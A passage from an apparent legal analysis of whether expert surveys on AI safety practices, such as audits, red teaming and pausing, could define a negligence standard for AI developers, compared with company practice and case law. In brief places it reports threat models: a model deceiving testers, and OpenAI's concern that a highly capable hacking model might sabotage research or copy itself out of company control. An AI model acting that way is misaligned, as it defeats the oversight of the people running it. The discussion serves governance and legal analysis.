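At least one lab already followed or had announced each of the first three practices. That may explain why they were on the list, but not why respondents liked them. If loyalty had inflated the lab employees' scores, they should be higher than those of people with no employer to defend, but the two groups' scores are almost identical.

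Pausing development and notifying a state actor would constrain the labs much more, and lab employees were less supportive of both. On notification, lab employees averaged 0.55, about halfway between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree", while academics averaged 1.45. The employees' average would give a claimant little support. But only four of the 51 respondents failed to endorse pausing, so at least 21 of the 25 lab employees must have agreed that a lab should stop developing a model that proves sufficiently dangerous. This is the best support in the survey for treating lab employees' answers as an admission.

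Neither gap was statistically significant. Each is more than twice its standard error, which would normally suggest a real difference if it were the only comparison. But comparing two groups on 50 practices should produce two or three gaps that large by chance, so the researchers set a stricter threshold. Even if the gaps are real, self-interest may not be the cause. The statement on notification did not specify which government body a lab should notify, and people who might have to do this are more likely to see the omission.

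In the last three rows, lab employees gave more support than outsiders to publishing risk assessments, having a board committee on risk, and scrutiny by other labs. Their support for the first two looks candid, particularly for the committee, because the researchers had found no sign that any lab had one. Their support for scrutiny by other labs is harder to interpret, since it would also give each lab an early look at its rivals' models. These three statements were optional, and only about 30 people in the comparison rated each.

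An employee's interests also differ from the company's. The researchers picked people with a record in AI safety and governance, then asked whether they agreed that a "significant fraction" of lab staff should work on safety, which people already doing that work could support without giving anything up.

A company does not necessarily lose when its staff call for precautions. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators say that the two companies seem to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. If these analysts and evaluators are right about 2026, the companies may have had similar motives in 2023.

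Finally, every statement was about what "AGI labs", in the plural, should do. Participants at the researchers' workshop said that a lab might give up profit for safety only if the other labs did the same. An employee could sincerely want a rule that all labs pause, but think that a lab that paused alone would only lose its lead. A developer sued for failing to pause would make this argument.

### Answers that might end up in court

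The paper notes that respondents do not represent the organisations they work for. Some Google DeepMind staff endorsed external red teams, but that does not mean the company did.

A lawyer could not show how a particular employee answered, because the researchers collected names and opinions in separate questionnaires to keep the answers anonymous. But a claimant can sometimes infer how a company's employees answered as a group. Since 50 of the 51 respondents endorsed external red teams, at least 10 of the 11 named Google DeepMind employees must have done so. That would help in cross-examining a Google DeepMind witness who claimed that the company's own experts saw no need for outsiders. The same calculation is of little use for practices that divided respondents.

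People may also answer differently once they know that their answers could help set a legal standard. Lab employees were already aware of liability risk in general in 2023, since workshop participants named it among the obstacles to agreeing on best practices. But the survey was presented as a contribution to best practices, and respondents had no particular reason to expect a court to use the results.

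If a court relied on the 2023 figures to find a developer negligent and researchers then repeated the survey, some companies would probably tell their staff not to take part. Employees who took part might choose "I don't know" on the expensive practices, or ask a company lawyer first. Campaigners for strict rules would have the opposite incentive, since each "strongly agree" might help raise the standard. The new answers would be more up to date than the 2023 ones but might well be less honest.

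### Researchers with a cause

The 2024 survey's first three authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A developer's lawyer would raise this early in cross-examination. The affiliation doesn't mean that anyone altered the answers. A sponsor's views are more likely to affect which experts are invited, which of them reply, which measures they rate and how the researchers describe the results.

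There is some sign of the last of these. Uuk and colleagues warn against reading the ratings as endorsements, but they write in their executive summary that the results suggest effective regulation "should mandate" robust reporting and independent oversight. Someone who read only the summary would think the experts had asked for laws, although the survey's instructions were to assume that the laws already existed.

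The Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the 2023 survey, is a research organisation rather than a campaign group, but it had connections to some of its respondents. One of the 33 named respondents, Robert Trager, gave the Centre as his affiliation. Two others worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. It would be difficult to avoid all such connections in so small a field, and nobody has shown that they changed the results, but they make it harder to present the survey as the work of outsiders.

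The two surveys are also not fully independent of each other. Noemi Dreksler of the Centre was an author of both, and Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures. If the 2023 survey left out an important practice, the later one could easily have left it out too.

To guard against the suspicion that they had steered their results, Schuett and colleagues pre-registered the survey, putting their plans on record in advance, and published the questionnaire, the code and most of the data. Pre-registration makes it difficult to drop an inconvenient question, or to try several analyses and report only the most flattering. An opposing expert can recalculate every percentage from the published data.

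The researchers also disclosed their departures from the plan. They dropped a planned regression on sector and gender because the sample was too small, and they added some headline figures, including the number of practices that a majority supported. Disclosing these changes was careful practice and would help the researchers if they testified in court.

But the most important choices came before the registration. A team can register a biased list of experts and a one-sided set of statements, follow its plan exactly, and publish data that anyone can check. The researchers also withheld each respondent's sector and gender to protect anonymity. That was reasonable in a survey of 51 people who mostly knew each other's work, but outsiders can't check the sector results as a result, including the puzzling difference between the overall means and the means for individual practices. A court could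 ask for the withheld data under a confidentiality order, if the researchers still had it.

### A survey and a petition

In July 2026, a much larger number of insiders signed a public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The website of the statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories employed by frontier AI companies. The number rose quickly. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure for the first day, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives the figure reported a day later.

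Unlike the 2023 survey, the petition gives its signatories' names and job titles. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A lawyer can therefore tell who said what and call those people as witnesses.

The petition provides no data on the people who didn't sign. Its website doesn't state how many employees the organisers approached, how many refused or how many never heard of it. The 1,171 signatories would be 39 per cent of those who had the chance to sign if there were 3,000 such people, but 4 per cent if there were 30,000. A survey counts people who strongly disagree, whereas a petition records only those who agree. The 1,171 signatures therefore show that many insiders hold a view, but the 51 survey answers are better evidence of how opinion divides.

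Signing wasn't clearly against the employer's interest either. According to Stan, Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the initiative, according to a July 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. An employee who signs publicly after the chief executive has signed risks much less than one who signs in defiance of the company. Some may even have felt that not signing would look odd, a pressure the anonymous respondents of 2023 didn't face.

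People with quite different opinions can also sign the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment on the website that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause later, not a pause now. Both positions fit the wording, and the organisers did not ask signatories to choose between them.

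For a negligence claim, the text matters more than the number of signatories. It mentions no evaluation, red team or audit that developers should carry out, so it offers little evidence of the standard of care. It may help a defendant, because the signatories say that competitive pressure discourages any company from slowing down alone and that tools for managing the pace of frontier AI development as a whole do not yet exist. A claimant could cite it to show that harm was foreseeable, since the signatories warn of a "real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to control it. In a claim against Anthropic or OpenAI, the company's official endorsement would be far stronger evidence of foreseeability than anything its staff said.

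Companies have since promised precautions in their own names. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment in September 2026 focused on independent audits and internal controls. If one of these companies later released a model without an independent audit and someone was hurt, the claimant would cite that commitment before citing any survey of employees.

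## Do companies do what the experts endorse?

The commitment to independent audits that six companies signed in September 2026 concerns future conduct. A court interested in custom needs to know what developers did before particular releases, which opinion surveys don't measure. Schuett and colleagues reported a little evidence of this in 2023. OpenAI had commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to look for dangerous abilities in GPT-4 before releasing it, and red teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The only evidence the researchers found on third-party model audits was OpenAI's announcement that it planned to commission some.

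Much more is public now. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy organisation whose staff led the 2024 survey of mitigations. It covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute relied mainly on what companies publish, especially system cards (the reports that accompany new models). It also sent the companies a questionnaire, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

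The table compares the 2023 endorsements with this evidence and with three state laws on large frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

| Practice | Endorsed in 2023 | Documented practice, mid-2026 | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 50 of 51 | Five of nine companies reported some for their flagship model | All three: publish a summary of risk assessments made under the company's own framework |
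| External red teaming | 50 of 51 | Four of nine named outside testers | All three: disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| Third-party audits | 50 of 51 | None of nine reported an independent review of its safety evaluations | Illinois: annual audit from 2028 |
| Staged release | 47 of 51 | A few examples; the index does not track it | No requirement in the provisions the index summarises |
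| Risk assessment before internal use | 28 of 36, for treating internal deployment like external deployment | Meta's outside tests came before broad internal use, OpenAI's after it | California: the published framework must cover internal use |

### Testing before release

Dangerous capability evaluations are now routine at the leading American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported testing whether their flagship models could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. xAI reported a few tests on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but none on AI research. The Future of Life Institute found no such evaluations in the documents for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Z.ai published a score on a cybersecurity benchmark, but not as part of a risk assessment. These four companies may have run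 tests they did not publish.

If a company released a powerful model without any such evaluation, a claimant could now prove the custom directly from its rivals' system cards. The 2023 survey would add little beyond evidence that experts supported the custom. The claimant would still have to argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are the right comparison. The company could point to the four companies that published no evaluations, and the claimant might answer that some of those companies' models were less capable and needed less testing.

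Evidence of what companies do is also more specific than the survey statements. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Their testers included specialist firms such as Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and Irregular, which works on cybersecurity. Anthropic named one outside organisation, Britain's AI Security Institute. These exercises were more substantial than a weekend of testing by crowdworkers would be.

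Even so, the fact that some companies took three weeks does not show that three weeks was enough if the fault would have taken two months to find. Some of the work also goes beyond red teaming in the narrow sense, because it involves measuring what a model can do as well as attacking its safeguards. Outside firms did both for OpenAI.

The leading companies don't do everything that the institute looks for. None reported a human uplift trial for its flagship model. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic had run them for the previous version of its model, Claude Opus 4.6, so they were possible. We can't tell from the 2023 ratings whether a developer should repeat them for every new version.

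### Audits and written commitments

The widest gap between endorsement and practice is on audits, although its size depends on what counts as an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Hiring a firm to attack a model for two weeks does not meet this definition, because auditors would also examine the company's own tests, its security and how it makes decisions.

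Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. A developer could therefore argue that its outside testing was the best kind of audit available, and that the experts of 2023 can't have expected more.

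Companies' published safety frameworks set out their commitments on audits and other precautions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. Each score runs from 0 per cent, if the framework does not mention the subject, to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

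Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. These scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark. A hypothetical company that adopted the best commitments across the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, which may be a more useful figure for a court. It suggests that most companies could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

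G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent on external audits for committing to have its compliance with its framework audited every year. Anthropic scored 75 per cent. It had committed to an outside review roughly once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had held the required meetings without asking whether the model was safe. Anthropic's scores are for the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

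### Staged release and internal use

The evidence on staged release is thin, even though the practice is popular. None of the index's 37 indicators measures it, and the institute mentions restricted release only in passing. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the institute describes such systems as ones their makers thought too consequential to release without robust restriction. A safeguarded successor, Fable 5, became publicly available in June 2026. This is roughly what the 2023 statement recommended, but one prominent case does not show that staged release is customary. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5's suspension, so restrictions on a model do not always reflect the developer's judgment.

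The index's question about internal use was narrower than the 2023 statement. It was whether outside safety tests came before or after many teams within the company had begun using the model. Meta answered "before" and OpenAI "after". Neither answer shows whether the company had assessed the risks itself beforehand. One other company said its formal rules for internal use were less stringent than those for public release. With so few answers, it is hard to call any approach customary.

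### What rests on the companies' word

Anyone can check Stelling and colleagues' scores against the frameworks. But a framework records what a company says it will do, and they warn that a company may do more or less than it promised. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card even though its framework said it would share evaluation results. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could earn a high mark for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch anything.

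The index comes closer to measuring conduct, since its section on risk assessment covers tests that companies reported carrying out. However, the Future of Life Institute could not verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were true. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, but the institute's experts graded Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments, while other assessments also count evidence such as system cards and safety research. The institute's evidence is more relevant than the framework scores for proving custom.

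Outside testers can confirm some of what companies report, but often only with permission. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about a model once it is public, but they need its approval to publish what they found before release. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of outside findings and has the final say on it. METR published a report after OpenAI reviewed it, and stated that the review had not changed its conclusions. A court can order a defendant to hand over the full results of its tests, but the court will usually know less about the defendant's rivals, whose conduct makes up the custom.

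These sources are also less independent of the opinion surveys than they look. Stelling and colleagues note that many of their criteria include practices that the 2023 respondents supported, so a low score partly reflects a departure from what those respondents supported. Robert Trager, a named respondent to the 2023 survey, was one of the index's seven graders. Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung worked on both the 2023 survey and the auditing paper, and SaferAI helped write the G42 framework that SaferAI researchers later ranked third. An opposing lawyer would object if a claimant presented these works as separate groups of experts reaching the same view, although the overlap doesn't make a quotation from a system card less accurate.

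### What a gap proves

Suppose a developer releases a model in mid-2026 without an independent audit, and a fault that an auditor would have found injures someone. The claimant can show that 50 of 51 experts endorsed audits in 2023 and that, three years later, none of nine major companies had documented an independent review of its safety evaluations. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant would argue that the whole industry had lagged, like the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

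The developer would answer that the endorsement was an aspiration. The 2023 statement set no date for labs to begin audits, and Brundage and colleagues still described the standards for working with outside assessors as "nascent" in January 2026. Good assessors are also scarce. METR chose not to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 directly, partly for lack of capacity. A developer can't buy an audit that nobody is yet able to carry out, whereas any tug owner could buy a ready-made radio.

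This answer works better against a demand for the most thorough audits than against a demand for any audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend their lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. G42's commitment to annual audits also makes it harder to call them impracticable, though it doesn't prove that the audits take place or are any good.

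The gap does not show why companies do less than experts endorse. Lab employees endorsed audits as readily as outsiders did in 2023, so cost, competition and secrecy seem likelier explanations than doubts about the value of audits. A judge might have little sympathy for these reasons if the danger was grave.

If a court applied the traditional American custom standard for doctors to developers, the same gap would defeat the claimant, because a company that skips an audit has not departed from custom if its peers skip them too. Custom can also move away from expert opinion. In 2023, 47 of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Some frameworks also let a company relax its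 safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. If courts treated custom as the standard of care, companies could lower that standard by copying each other's weaker practices. This is a strong reason to keep asking experts what developers should do, even where there is plenty of evidence about what developers actually do.

### From recommendation to legal duty

Published safety frameworks and audits have both moved from recommendation towards law, but frameworks have moved much faster. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve did, but Stelling and colleagues list six others that had promised to but had not, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI).

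Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers both internal use and public release of their models. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

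New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain similar disclosure rules. Both take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

These rules turn a voluntary framework into something a company can break, but leave much of its content to the company. A developer could apparently satisfy the disclosure rule on outside evaluators by reporting that it had used none. A framework that says the company "may consider" a pause is also hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

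Europe's rules on outside testing are more demanding. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven to be comparably safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators despite reasonable efforts.

Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its law requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of the documents that the law requires the developer to publish. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must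 publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor must judge whether the developer has complied with its duties under the Act concerning its framework. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit that measures companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies. Under the Act, a company with an undemanding framework might pass easily and still have been careless. But from 2028 a claimant will often have an auditor's report on the defendant, and on its main competitors, written before the dispute began. Expert surveys will not be needed to establish whether large developers commission audits.

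### The date of the release

Courts judge care by what the defendant knew, or should have known, when it acted. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), spinal anaesthetics given in 1947 paralysed two patients because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles", and the Court of Appeal found no negligence because doctors did not generally know of this danger until 1951.

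For the same reason, a claimant can't use expert opinions from 2026 to condemn a release in 2024. Experts may have changed their minds because of accidents that happened in between, possibly including the claimant's own. In the lawsuits over GPT-4o, which concern testing in spring 2024, the 2023 survey is admissible as evidence of what experts thought at the time, but most of the later evidence is not. The survey of mitigations came in August 2024 and the survey on thresholds that autumn. The frameworks assessment, the index and the auditing paper are later still. These later sources could help with a question that doesn't depend on the date, such as whether a longer test would have found the fault, but not with whether a careful developer would have known to run it.

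Applying the 2023 survey to a release in 2026 is less of a problem, because knowledge seldom disappears. A developer could hardly claim in 2026 never to have heard of outside red teams when nearly all the experts surveyed three years earlier had recommended them. The survey therefore gives a minimum for what the industry knew. It doesn't show that experts still favour each practice, or that a version adequate in 2023 is still adequate. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the latest models could pass nearly all of one common type of hacking test. A developer that ran only such tests in 2026 would be doing what the experts endorsed in 2023, but would learn very little about how dangerous its model was.

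The lukewarm 2023 result on internal use is an even weaker guide to a later release. In 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that internal use becomes a risk in itself once a model is very good at hacking, because the model might be able to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. A developer that skipped an internal risk assessment in 2026 could not safely rely on the mild support for such assessments in 2023.

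The relevant date can also be later than the release. A chatbot usually stays on sale for months, and its developer can change or withdraw it at any time. If researchers discover a danger in March and the model injures someone in June, the claimant can argue that the developer was careless in April and May, whatever it knew at launch. In 2023, 36 of 37 respondents agreed that labs should keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after deployment. A pre-launch audit might not protect the developer, since Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

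## Can a survey show that a body of opinion is large enough and responsible?

Under the Bolam test, a developer can depart from what most of its rivals do and still escape liability if a responsible body of its peers accepts its conduct. A court has to decide how many experts make a body and whether their opinion is responsible. Although a survey counts opinions, it is doubtful evidence even of size in England, because the body can be very small.

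### How many experts make a body of opinion?

The main English case on size is the Court of Appeal's *De Freitas v O'Brien and Connolly* (1995). A spinal operation had left a patient in severe pain. A spinal surgeon operated again to check whether something was pressing on a nerve root, although neither her symptoms nor the imaging clearly suggested it. Her experts said that exploratory surgery was unjustified without clearer signs, while the surgeon's experts, who were spinal specialists, thought it necessary. CaseMine's summary of the judgment, *De Freitas v. O'Brien*, records her objection that these specialists were a very small and unrepresentative group. They numbered about 11, among more than 1,000 surgeons in the wider field. The court still accepted them as a responsible body because it judged them by their reputation and expertise rather than their number.

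The case does not set a minimum of 11 people or 1.1 per cent. One issue was whether spinal surgery had become a speciality with its own standards. If it had, the 11 were a large part of the relevant profession rather than a tiny part of a larger one. An AI developer could argue that its only peers are the people who decide when to release the most capable models. But if there are 100 such people, 1.1 per cent of them is about one person, which is too few to be a body of opinion.

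Pennsylvania law requires more. In *Jones v. Chidester*, decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 1992, a patient blamed his nerve damage on a tourniquet that a surgeon had used while operating on his leg. Experts disagreed about whether the surgeon's technique was acceptable. Under the state's "two schools of thought" doctrine, a doctor has a complete defence if he followed one of two accepted approaches. The trial judge told the jury that an approach qualified if a "reputable and respected" body of experts supported it, and the jury found for the surgeon.

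The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ordered a new trial because the judge had not addressed how many professionals must support a school of thought. The court required "a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals". They need not be a majority, but a "small minority" is not enough. The court declined to set a minimum number. It relied partly on its decision in *Brannan v. Lankenau Hospital* (1980), where an expert had conceded that a "small respected body" of doctors disagreed with him. The court had thought this far short of a considerable number. The 11 surgeons in *De Freitas* might well have failed the same test.

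Most other American states whose decisions the court reviewed looked at the quality of the support rather than its quantity. Arizona, Florida and Washington, for example, required only a "respectable minority", which is close to the English position. The Australian statutes that require peers to "widely" accept the conduct are at the other extreme, and 11 surgeons in 1,000 could hardly satisfy them.

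### What a survey of 51 people can miss

If 1.1 per cent of a large profession, the proportion in *De Freitas*, think that a developer may properly release a powerful model without an audit, a survey of 51 randomly chosen members has only about a 43 per cent chance of including anyone who holds that view. The chance that any one member does not hold it is 0.989, so the chance that none of the 51 holds it is 0.989 to the power of 51, or about 57 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person who holds the view, the researchers would need answers from about 271 people.

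| Share of the profession holding the view | Chance that a random sample of 51 includes at least one holder | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 43% | 271 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 5% | 93% | 59 |
| 10% | more than 99% | 29 |

In a profession of exactly 1,000 people, the figures for the top row would be slightly better, at 44 per cent and about 240 people.

Even if nobody in a random sample of 51 dissents, the survey shows with 95 per cent confidence only that dissenters make up less than about 5.7 per cent of the profession. A profession of 1,000 people could still include more than 50 dissenters, about five times the number of surgeons in *De Freitas*.

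In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found seven practices that no respondent disagreed with, including risk assessment before deployment, dangerous capability evaluations and screening customers before giving them access to a powerful model. Even a random sample of that size could not prove that the profession is unanimous on these practices, though a claimant might argue that it is.

The real sample was not random, so the arithmetic does not strictly apply to it. The researchers could not have invited members of any small group of sceptics they did not know about, but if they had looked for sceptics, they could have found some with far fewer than 271 invitations.

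On external red teaming, one of the 51 respondents disagreed. In a random sample, that result would be compatible with dissent anywhere from about one person in 2,000 to one in ten, so it doesn't settle whether a dissenting body of opinion exists.

Fifty-one answers are much more useful when the legal test is wide acceptance, because showing that a view is common takes a much smaller survey than ruling out a small minority. If 40 of 51 randomly chosen Australian practitioners said that a release was competent practice, the true share would probably lie between about 65 and 88 per cent. That estimate is not very precise, but a court could reasonably call any share in that range wide acceptance.

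### Who gains from the count?

Suppose researchers have asked experts, in a good random survey, whether a competent developer could have released a particular model without an outside audit. The table shows who would gain from each of two possible results. The table covers only the size of the group that holds an opinion, so a court could still reject that opinion as illogical.

| Legal rule | About 1% accept the release | About 20% accept the release |
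|---|---|---|
| Bolam test | Neither side gains much, since 1% may be a responsible body | The developer |
| Pennsylvania's "considerable number" | The claimant, since this looks like a small minority | Probably the developer |
| Australian "wide acceptance" | The claimant | Probably the claimant |
| Ordinary negligence | The claimant | The claimant, less strongly |

An English claimant has to prove negligence, so doubt about whether a small body of opinion exists helps the developer. The developer does not need a survey either, because it can call a few respected witnesses. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a commentary on *Bolitho*, notes that the experts in that case were divided five to three in favour of putting a tube into the child's airway. The trial judge had some sympathy with the argument that the tube was the safe choice, but he found for the hospital because he felt he was being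 asked to replace the experts' views with his own. The commentary objects that he would only have been preferring the five experts whose logic he found more convincing. Under the law as he understood it, he could not do that, and a survey with 500 experts on one side and 300 on the other would not have changed this.

In Pennsylvania the defendant has to prove that a second school of thought exists, but the state's Supreme Court did not want this to be difficult. The question goes to the jury if an expert gives factual reasons for believing that a considerable number of professionals agree with the defendant. A survey would be a better factual reason than one witness's impression of what colleagues think. The claimant could also use it in cross-examination if the witness had exaggerated.

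### Why numbers do not make an opinion responsible

A court can reject a view that almost everyone in a profession holds. Nearly all solicitors in Hong Kong used to complete mortgages by handing over the lender's money in return for a promise from the borrower's solicitor to send the signed documents later. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), a dishonest solicitor had disappeared with the money. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Hong Kong, held the lender's solicitors negligent. A survey showing overwhelming support for the practice among solicitors would not have protected them from liability. In *De Freitas*, by contrast, the support of about 1 per cent of surgeons was enough.

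The argument that a survey cannot show that an opinion is responsible has three premises:

1. A court accepts an opinion as responsible only if the people who hold it have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend.
2. The 2023 survey recorded ratings and did not ask for reasons.
3. A rating alone does not show whether the respondent weighed anything.

It follows that the survey shows how many experts hold a view but not whether the view is defensible.

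The Singapore Court of Appeal (2002) explained the first premise in *Khoo v Gunapathy*, a case about radiation treatment of a patient's brain. It read *Bolitho* as requiring two stages. The judge first asks whether the expert considered the competing risks and benefits, and a bare assertion fails at this stage. The judge then asks whether the conclusion is defensible, meaning that it is internally consistent and does not contradict known facts. For example, an expert could not support an approach while admitting that he would have done the opposite in the same situation. The court did not want judges to go further and reject any opinion they found unreasonable, because that would leave little of the Bolam test.

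The second premise is true of the 2023 survey, but not of every later survey. Most of the disagreement is likely to be about the third premise.

Researchers might try to get around the problem by asking experts to rate reasons as well as practices. But a majority can accept each step of an argument even when only a minority accepts all of them. Suppose 60 of 90 experts think an outside red team would probably miss a model's dangerous faults, and 60 of the 90 think hiring one would cause a serious delay. As few as 30 may believe both. If the case for releasing the model without a red team depends on both points, a lawyer who combined the two majorities could be describing an argument that only a third of the experts accept. A judge therefore needs to see the reasoning of individual experts.

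### What standing and written reasons can add

A lawyer could reply to the third premise that an expert's standing is itself some evidence of careful thought. English judges generally accept this. In *Bolitho*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that the support of distinguished experts will usually demonstrate that an opinion is reasonable, because a reasonable view about risk presupposes that the experts have weighed the risks. *Luc Jones v Taunton and Somerset NHS Foundation Trust* quotes a later judge, Mr Justice Green, as saying that a court will give "substantial weight" to a body of appropriate expert opinion even if another body condemns the same conduct. Parklane Plowden's *Bolitho Arguments The devil is in the expert evidence* describes a failed appeal in which the patient's side had no expert evidence to undermine the opposing body's opinion. It is hard to show that such an opinion is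 unreasonable, and a lawyer cannot do so just by pointing out that reasons are missing.

A rating from a leading specialist is therefore worth more than the third premise suggests, but still much less than testimony. The experts in *Bolitho* had considered what happened to one child over one afternoon. The respondents in 2023 rated general statements about all AGI labs, spending about 15 seconds on each. It is reasonable to presume that an expert witness has weighed the risks of the disputed treatment, but it is hard to justify presuming that a survey respondent has weighed the risks of a release the survey did not mention.

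The way expert witnesses reason in court can also decide a case. In *Nidri v Moorfields Eye Hospital NHS Trust*, the judge found that the hospital's methods were somewhat outdated but met the standard of care. The hospital benefited from having balanced and consistent experts, while the patient's expert was dogmatic. A judge could not see such a difference in anonymous survey ratings.

The standing of the majority does not help a claimant much under *Bolam*. The support of fifty distinguished experts for red teaming does not show that the one remaining expert was irresponsible, just as the claimant's five experts in *Bolitho* did not defeat the defendant's three.

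Written reasons can give a court more of what it needs to judge whether an opinion is responsible. The 2024 survey of mitigations and the survey on thresholds both let experts explain their answers, and a judge could apply the two stages from *Khoo v Gunapathy* to those explanations. Suppose one expert writes only that "Outside red teams are unnecessary." That opinion fails at the first stage because it gives no reasons. Another expert writes that the firms available in 2024 knew little about biological weapons, that the developer's own team knew more, and that bringing in outsiders would have given more people access to dangerous material. This opinion passes the first stage because it weighs the risks of both courses. It could still fail at the second if the claimant proved that a well-qualified firm was available and had already found serious faults in similar models.

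A court can't question an expert who has only left a short comment, though. A judge would want to know whether the expert had considered giving outsiders limited access, and whether the answer would be the same for a more capable model. If the expert had also "strongly agreed" that developers should commission outside red teams, the claimant's lawyer would ask why this release was an exception. The expert may have a good answer, but would probably have to come to court to give it.

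Courts might also scrutinize AI experts more closely than they scrutinize doctors. The Singapore Court of Appeal thought that judges were well equipped to assess the practices of lawyers but not medical science. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is at least as technical as much of medicine. But whether a company should have delayed a release to let the testers finish is partly a business decision, and judges have plenty of experience assessing those.

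### When experts endorse a practice whose methods are unsettled

Even before anyone knows how to test for a danger reliably, experts can agree that developers should test for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and attributes it to the speed of technical change. This is compatible with the near-unanimity of 2023, which was about whether to test, not how.

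Ziosi and colleagues sort the field's open problems by cause, which would matter in court. Some problems exist because researchers have not agreed on a method. This would help a developer relying on Bolam, since several methods might each have responsible supporters. Others exist because AI companies' practices conflict with established ways of managing risk. There the claimant can point to the established method and ask the developer's experts to justify the departure. In the rest, experts agree on what to do but companies do it badly. These are the best cases for a claimant, because the developer cannot defend itself by pointing to scientific disagreement. A 98 per cent endorsement of "dangerous capability evaluations" does not show which of these categories a particular test falls into.

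Lawyers should be careful about inferring that an area is well developed because few problems are listed for it. The researchers warn that such an area may instead be so poorly understood that nobody can yet say clearly what its problems are.

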